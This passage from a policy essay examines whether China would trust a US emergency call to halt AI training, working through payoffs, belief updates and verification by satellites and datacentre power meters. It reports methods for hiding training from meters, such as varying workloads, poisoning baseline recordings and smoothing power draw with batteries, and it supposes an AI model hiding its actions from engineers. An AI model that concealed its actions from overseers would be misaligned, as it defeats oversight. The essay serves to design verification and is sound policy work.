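These payoffs treat a disaster as only slightly worse than losing some ground in a race. Suppose instead that, in the face of a real danger, a shared halt is worth 10 points more than training alone, not 1. The condition becomes *p* ≥ 2 / (1 + 11*d*), and the listener needs far less trust:

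| Belief if a neutral source warns | Belief if a rival warns | Trust needed if the danger is mild | Trust needed if the danger is grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | No amount is enough | 71% |
| 80% | 44% | No amount is enough | 34% |
| 95% | 79% | 78% | 21% |

The last column also applies to a mild danger if the listener would lose a tenth as much from the halt, because only the ratio of the danger to that loss matters. A listener therefore needs much less belief in the call to accept a three-day halt than a year-long one, if three days are enough to deal with the danger.

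### What makes misreading worse in an emergency

A listener with a few hours to decide must rely mostly on what he already thought of the caller, and haste seems to make him more likely to refuse. Even if he believes the warning, he may lack the means to stop quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that governments build the capability for a coordinated halt in advance.

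The best evidence that an AI system is dangerous may be risky to share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts some testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on the two countries' government AI safety institutes, adds that leaked information could help competing states catch up. A country in the lead also has reason to hold back because, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), joint safety work might help its rival more than itself.

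So the more alarming the American discovery is, the more reason the Americans have to keep the details secret. The official in Beijing would then receive a grave warning with little proof, just as he would if the Americans had made it up.

#### Leads, lags and chips

A call for a halt can look self-serving whether the caller is ahead or behind. In September 2026 President Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as the Associated Press reported. An official who takes this literally may prefer being the only one training to a shared halt, even when the danger is real. No amount of trust would then persuade him to stop, and he would probably assume that his rival thinks the same way.

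If the country ahead in AI calls for a halt, its rivals have a further reason to worry, because even an honest halt would leave them facing a stronger power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show its adversaries that it would not threaten their existence, even if its AI systems could easily overpower them. One of its suggestions is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. But the paper notes that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. Such a document would be especially weak reassurance in an emergency, when the caller might be reporting that a model has stopped doing what its engineers intended.

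American chip controls make the call even harder for Beijing to accept. American companies could keep installing new chips during a halt in training, while the controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. The longer the halt lasts, the further behind China could be when training resumes. A Chinese official could see this problem without being biased against the proposal. The caller could answer the objection by also freezing new installations, though American companies would resist.

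### Can anyone see an AI halt?

When Nixon gave up germ weapons, the Soviet Union could see that he had destroyed the stocks but could not rule out a hidden laboratory. Large AI systems are harder to hide than a laboratory because they use so much electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a halt, notes that one H100, a widely used AI chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its heat and power lines.

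*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. It cites a test in which an automated system recognised all the data centres above that size and none below it.

Finding a data centre does not show whether it is training a model or answering users' questions, because the same chips can do both and run hot either way. An outsider could more easily tell that a site had stopped training if the owner switched it off entirely. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown the reliable fallback when other checks leave doubt. Shutdown would also be a costly signal, because the company could no longer serve its customers from that site.

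#### Meters

A country that wants to stop training but keep serving users could let a rival or a neutral inspector check this by installing power meters. During training, many chips calculate together, then use less power while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Answering users' questions usually produces no such regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. With five minutes of readings at a time and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of training that the operator did not try to hide. The most successful of the eight disguises they tried was to vary the amount of work between pauses, which concealed the training in 73% of five-minute periods. But over a whole day the meter still detected 87% of such runs, and in a small test with real training,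 the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

No one has yet checked the simulation against a real data centre. A large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm of the power draw, so an inspector might need a second meter on the other side of the battery. Some permitted computing also draws power in a regular rhythm and could set off the alarm, which in a crisis might convince a nervous government that the side that called for the halt was cheating.

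In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a faster method on a single real chip. He recorded the chip's electric current during permitted work and set an alarm to go off when the current looked different. The alarm detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

This speed depends on an inspector having recorded the permitted work beforehand. An operator who secretly trains during the recording can teach the alarm to ignore training. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of honest work completely concealed one kind of hidden training. The alarm did not go off during honest work, so the inspector would not have noticed a fault. Two governments would therefore need to arrange careful inspections before a crisis to get a quick answer during one.

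If the treaty also permits small training runs, inspectors must know how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson et al., 2026) found that total power use puts only a weak limit on hidden computing when the operator tries to cheat.

#### Hidden sites

Meters cannot help at undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest are probably traceable, but perhaps a million are not. A country that tried hard could conceal 10,000 chips in one place, and possibly 100,000.

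Whether this would defeat a halt depends on how much computing a dangerous training run needs. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, hidden sites would reach these limits in roughly the following times:

| Limit in operations | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
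|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10 months |

Anyone who cheated during a halt of a few weeks could do little if only the very largest training runs are dangerous, but even a three-day halt would be hard to verify if small runs are dangerous too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder.

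A long halt would also have to cover research, since better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that research has stopped, including whistleblower protection and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use. Checking research matters much less for a halt of a few days.

### What would make the call easier to believe

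A warning is most persuasive when the rival can find the same danger in its own systems. If an American model has learned to hide its actions from its engineers, the Americans can describe a test for this behavior without handing over the model, and Chinese engineers can run the test on a Chinese model.

Suppose the test has an 80% chance of finding the behaviour if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. A positive result would raise the official's belief in the danger from 44% to about 86%, and a negative one would lower it to about 15%. But the Singapore Consensus notes that rare or suppressed capabilities can be hard to bring out in a laboratory. An honest caller should therefore say how often the behaviour appeared and how many attempts it took, because the listener may otherwise take an unlucky negative result as proof of a trick.

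China already has officials and scientists who could judge such a result. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes Xi's call in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, and a national framework that lists loss of control as a risk. Chinese officials would probably trust their own experts more than any American document.

A neutral body could also confirm the danger. In the estimate above, this would raise the 44% back to 80%, since the whole reduction came from the rival's name. But Beijing would have to see the body as neutral, which it probably wouldn't if the body were a British or American institute, and the caller would have to let the body see the evidence.

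A call to halt is also less likely to be misread if the danger threatens both countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that takes precautions alone will weaken its own industry and may still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. An American government in that position has an honest reason to want China to stop, so its call looks less like a manoeuvre. If the Chinese model would do its worst damage in China, Beijing might be better off stopping even if the Americans did not, in which case it would not need to trust them.

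#### Stopping first

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which an American project has paused because of a catastrophic risk. It recommends that the United States tell China about the pause, offer verifiable evidence of the danger if possible and begin work on a treaty. The United States would already have made a sacrifice by pausing, which it would be less willing to do if it were lying about the danger. Pausing would also give it a new reason to want China to stop, but China could weigh that against the sacrifice.

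Suppose a caller would stop first with a probability of 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if the caller had invented it. A listener who was certain that the caller had stopped would then raise his belief in the danger from 44% to 78%, almost cancelling the effect of knowing that the call came from a rival.

But a cheat could announce a halt and keep training. Suppose meters are already in place at all the caller's data centres and a cheat would use the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found. Their simulated meter caught 44% of such runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. If it raises no alarm, the listener should believe roughly the following:

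| Time without an alarm | Chance that the danger is real | Chance that the caller has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 51% |
| 1 hour | 54% | 65% |
| 6 hours | 65% | 81% |
| 1 day | 70% | 89% |

With the payoffs for a mild danger, watching the readings for an hour is not enough to justify a halt, six hours is close to the break-even point and a day is enough. A caller who can safely wait a day should let the listener watch the readings for that long. If waiting that long is unsafe, switching off the data centres may be the only way left to convince the listener.

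Even if the caller really halts, a false alarm from a meter could make the listener mistake restraint for aggression. Acemoglu and Wolitzky warn about this kind of error. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on how the caller can explain a false alarm.

### When disbelief is right

Some emergency calls would be tricks. A country whose best training run had just failed could invent a danger to halt a rival's work and gain time to catch up. If governments obeyed every emergency call, they would reward lying and receive more false calls.

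A good record is only partial protection, because a hostile state may cooperate over small matters to win trust that it can exploit later, as in Kydd's model. A government could use the new incident channel to send honest alerts about small accidents for years, then send one false call for a halt. Its record would be weaker evidence about that call than about another small accident, because it would have more to gain by lying about the need for a halt.

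The listener can limit the damage from a false call by agreeing to a brief halt and extending it only if evidence arrives. If China is three to six months behind, stopping American companies for three days would close only about 2% or 3% of the gap, while a six-month halt could close all of it. Engineers can also save a copy of a model during training and resume from it, so a short halt need not waste the work already done.

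An honest caller can also be mistaken. If China stopped for three days and its engineers found nothing, Chinese officials would struggle to tell an American error from an American trick, and they would be less likely to believe the next warning. The Americans could reduce this risk by saying from the start how sure they were and, if they were wrong, by showing the Chinese what had misled them.
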